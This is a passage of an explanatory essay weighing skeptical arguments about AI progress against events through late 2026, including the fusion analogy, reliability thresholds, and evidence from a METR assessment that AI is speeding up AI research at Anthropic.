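*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why the effects might be slow. It distinguishes three stages: better AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own pace, and people and institutions set the pace of adoption. The essay's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their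 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still in medicine and other risky fields, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

Their argument explains the weak productivity figures well, but it also makes those figures a poor measure of what AI can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35-person staff did at the Council of Economic Advisers. This is compatible with the small effects he finds nationally, because most firms have not reorganized their work. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI.

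Other skeptics think the technology itself lacks something important. They point to several unsolved research problems:

- learning from a few examples, as people do, instead of thousands or millions
- continuing to learn on the job after training ends
- breaking a long plan into smaller plans and revising them along the way
- learning how the physical world works from video
- coping with situations unlike anything in the training data
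- doing all of this reliably

Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 network, took the last problem seriously. In 2023 an interviewer asked him what the most likely reason would be if the economic value of language models turned out to be disappointing. He thought that outcome unlikely but answered "reliability", because people would have to keep checking the results. He compared the models to a self-driving car that seems to do everything but still has a long way to go.

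### Skeptical claims that 2026 overtook

Some skeptics made claims specific enough to be proved wrong. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025) put the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1 percent. Events have since tested several of its reasons for that estimate.

| Claim in October 2025 | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models had made no new scientific discovery | AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open problems |
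| They would fail at a video game they had never seen | GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 |
| AI agents were unsuccessful and would not improve rapidly | OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours |
| Language models were mostly an economic disappointment | Two companies were earning $100 billion a year, but national productivity had barely changed |

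The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, and a computer checked every step. Williams thinks the proof may be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. He also recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI earned one in July 2025.

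After the proof, skeptics can no longer argue that language models only recombine what they have memorized. But mathematics is also the best possible subject for current training methods. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones, so it needs a way to tell which answers are correct. A computer can check a formal proof completely, but it is harder to check whether a research plan was wise. The same models can therefore prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at planning a project for Epoch.

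Bouchard could also correctly reply that none of these results shows a machine learning from a few examples or working with human reliability, both part of the essay's definition of AGI. But a forecast below 0.1 percent requires great confidence about what AI will fail to do for seven years, and several of the failures meant to justify that confidence ended within 14 months.

Replying to the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes questioned the claim that a new approach could not go from obscurity to AGI in seven years. He wrote that someone in 2018 would have found it equally absurd that an approach known from a paper or two would soon pass nearly every written exam. Bouchard answered that large progress in seven years is not necessarily enough progress. Both points are right, and together they support a wide range of dates for AGI.

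### Useful AI has arrived

Useful AI breaks the fusion pattern. It has working prototypes, people can legally buy it, and it is in common use. Flying cars reached the first two stages but never came into common use. A skeptic can still doubt that AI will transform the economy, or that current investors will get their money back. Railroads were useful even though many of their investors lost money.

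### Is the last part a threshold?

A fusion plasma that achieves 90 percent of the required gain produces nothing to sell. If human-level AI has a similar threshold, successes like today's could continue for decades without reaching it.

Much of the evidence suggests that AI progress will continue. AI takes over work one task at a time, as it did with Epoch's charts, and each task it masters has some value on its own. Developers can still improve AI at one job when it fails at another. They also learn from the failures of models already in use, while fusion engineers have no working power plant to learn from.

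Each task does have a threshold, though. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent doesn't put a task 65 percent of the way to automation, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Until a model meets all of them, a person has to find and fix its mistakes, which can take nearly as long as doing the work. Small errors also add up over a long job. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job correctly only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 82 percent. Modest gains in reliability can therefore make a model suddenly useful for long jobs, so a threshold can also make progress look slower than it is.

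If there is a real barrier, it is most likely to be judgment. Models are worst at choosing what to work on and noticing which results matter, and developers find these abilities the hardest to train. Pieraccini, who spent decades on speech recognition, expects other kinds of models to eventually replace language models and solve many of their problems. If judgment needs a new kind of model, nobody can predict when it will arrive by extending today's trends. But Fable 5.2's score on Epoch's tasks suggests that models have improved even at work that involves judgment, and no measure shows AI progress stopping the way the tokamak record did after 1995.

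The fusion comparison is therefore weak for human-level AI, though it could still prove right. Skeptics would have a strong case if scores on open-ended work had stayed flat while scores on mathematics and programming rose. So far, scores on open-ended work are low but rising.

### When AI helps to build AI

AI systems already write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. A tokamak can't design a better tokamak, and the closest equivalent in fusion is that a working reactor would supply neutrons for testing parts of the next one. Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the agents as research interns that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated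 AI researcher by March 2028.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on two rates. Suppose AI capability takes a year to double, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that good ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling takes 1.2 times as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, of a year, the third 0.64, and so on. Added together, all the doublings take

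1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

Capability would shoot up within five years, until it met some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes 1.6 times as much research as the last, it also takes about 7 percent longer, so progress would slow down even as AI did more of the work. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for half a century without an explosion in capability, so a feedback loop alone is not enough to cause one.

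The best public evidence on the actual speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the *AI 2027* forecasters to move their dates earlier. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

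The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but could only guess how much of it AI caused. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't judge how strong the case is.

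Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, other parts of research may soon set the pace. Researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and people decide which results to pursue. If AI speeds up a fraction *a* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

If AI made half the work of research 20 times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. This matches METR's estimate, though nobody knows whether these inputs are right. Making that half infinitely fast would only double the overall speed. If AI made nine-tenths of the work 20 times as fast, research would go almost seven times as fast.

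OpenAI's figures show that people still have substantial work to do. They set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and its agents fail at three-quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running models efficiently, according to Udinmwen. Running more copies of the agents may not help much. Pieraccini gave a trip-planning task to a single AI agent and to teams of agents, and the teams did no better with the same amount of computation. This is only weak evidence, because trip planning is much simpler than research.

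People who expect an explosion reply that none of these limits is fixed. Better AI could choose more informative experiments, get more from each chip and make the judgments that people now make. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and skeptics would most want to check that part of the report.

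Williams accepts that AI is improving rapidly and sees no reason in principle why machines could not do what people do. But he thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and believers in imminent superintelligence predict the largest and fastest change in history. He broadly sympathizes with skeptics who expect slower self-improvement, more uneven abilities and a more gradual transformation. Still, he thinks none of their arguments is decisive, and that the strongest dispute only the speed and scale of the change.

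That position fits the evidence for an intelligence explosion better than the fusion joke does. Fusion researchers have waited decades for a plasma that heats itself, while AI has probably already begun to speed up its own development. A single doubling of the pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain from automating the easier half of the work. The two would look the same at this stage, and only a further rise in the pace would distinguish them.
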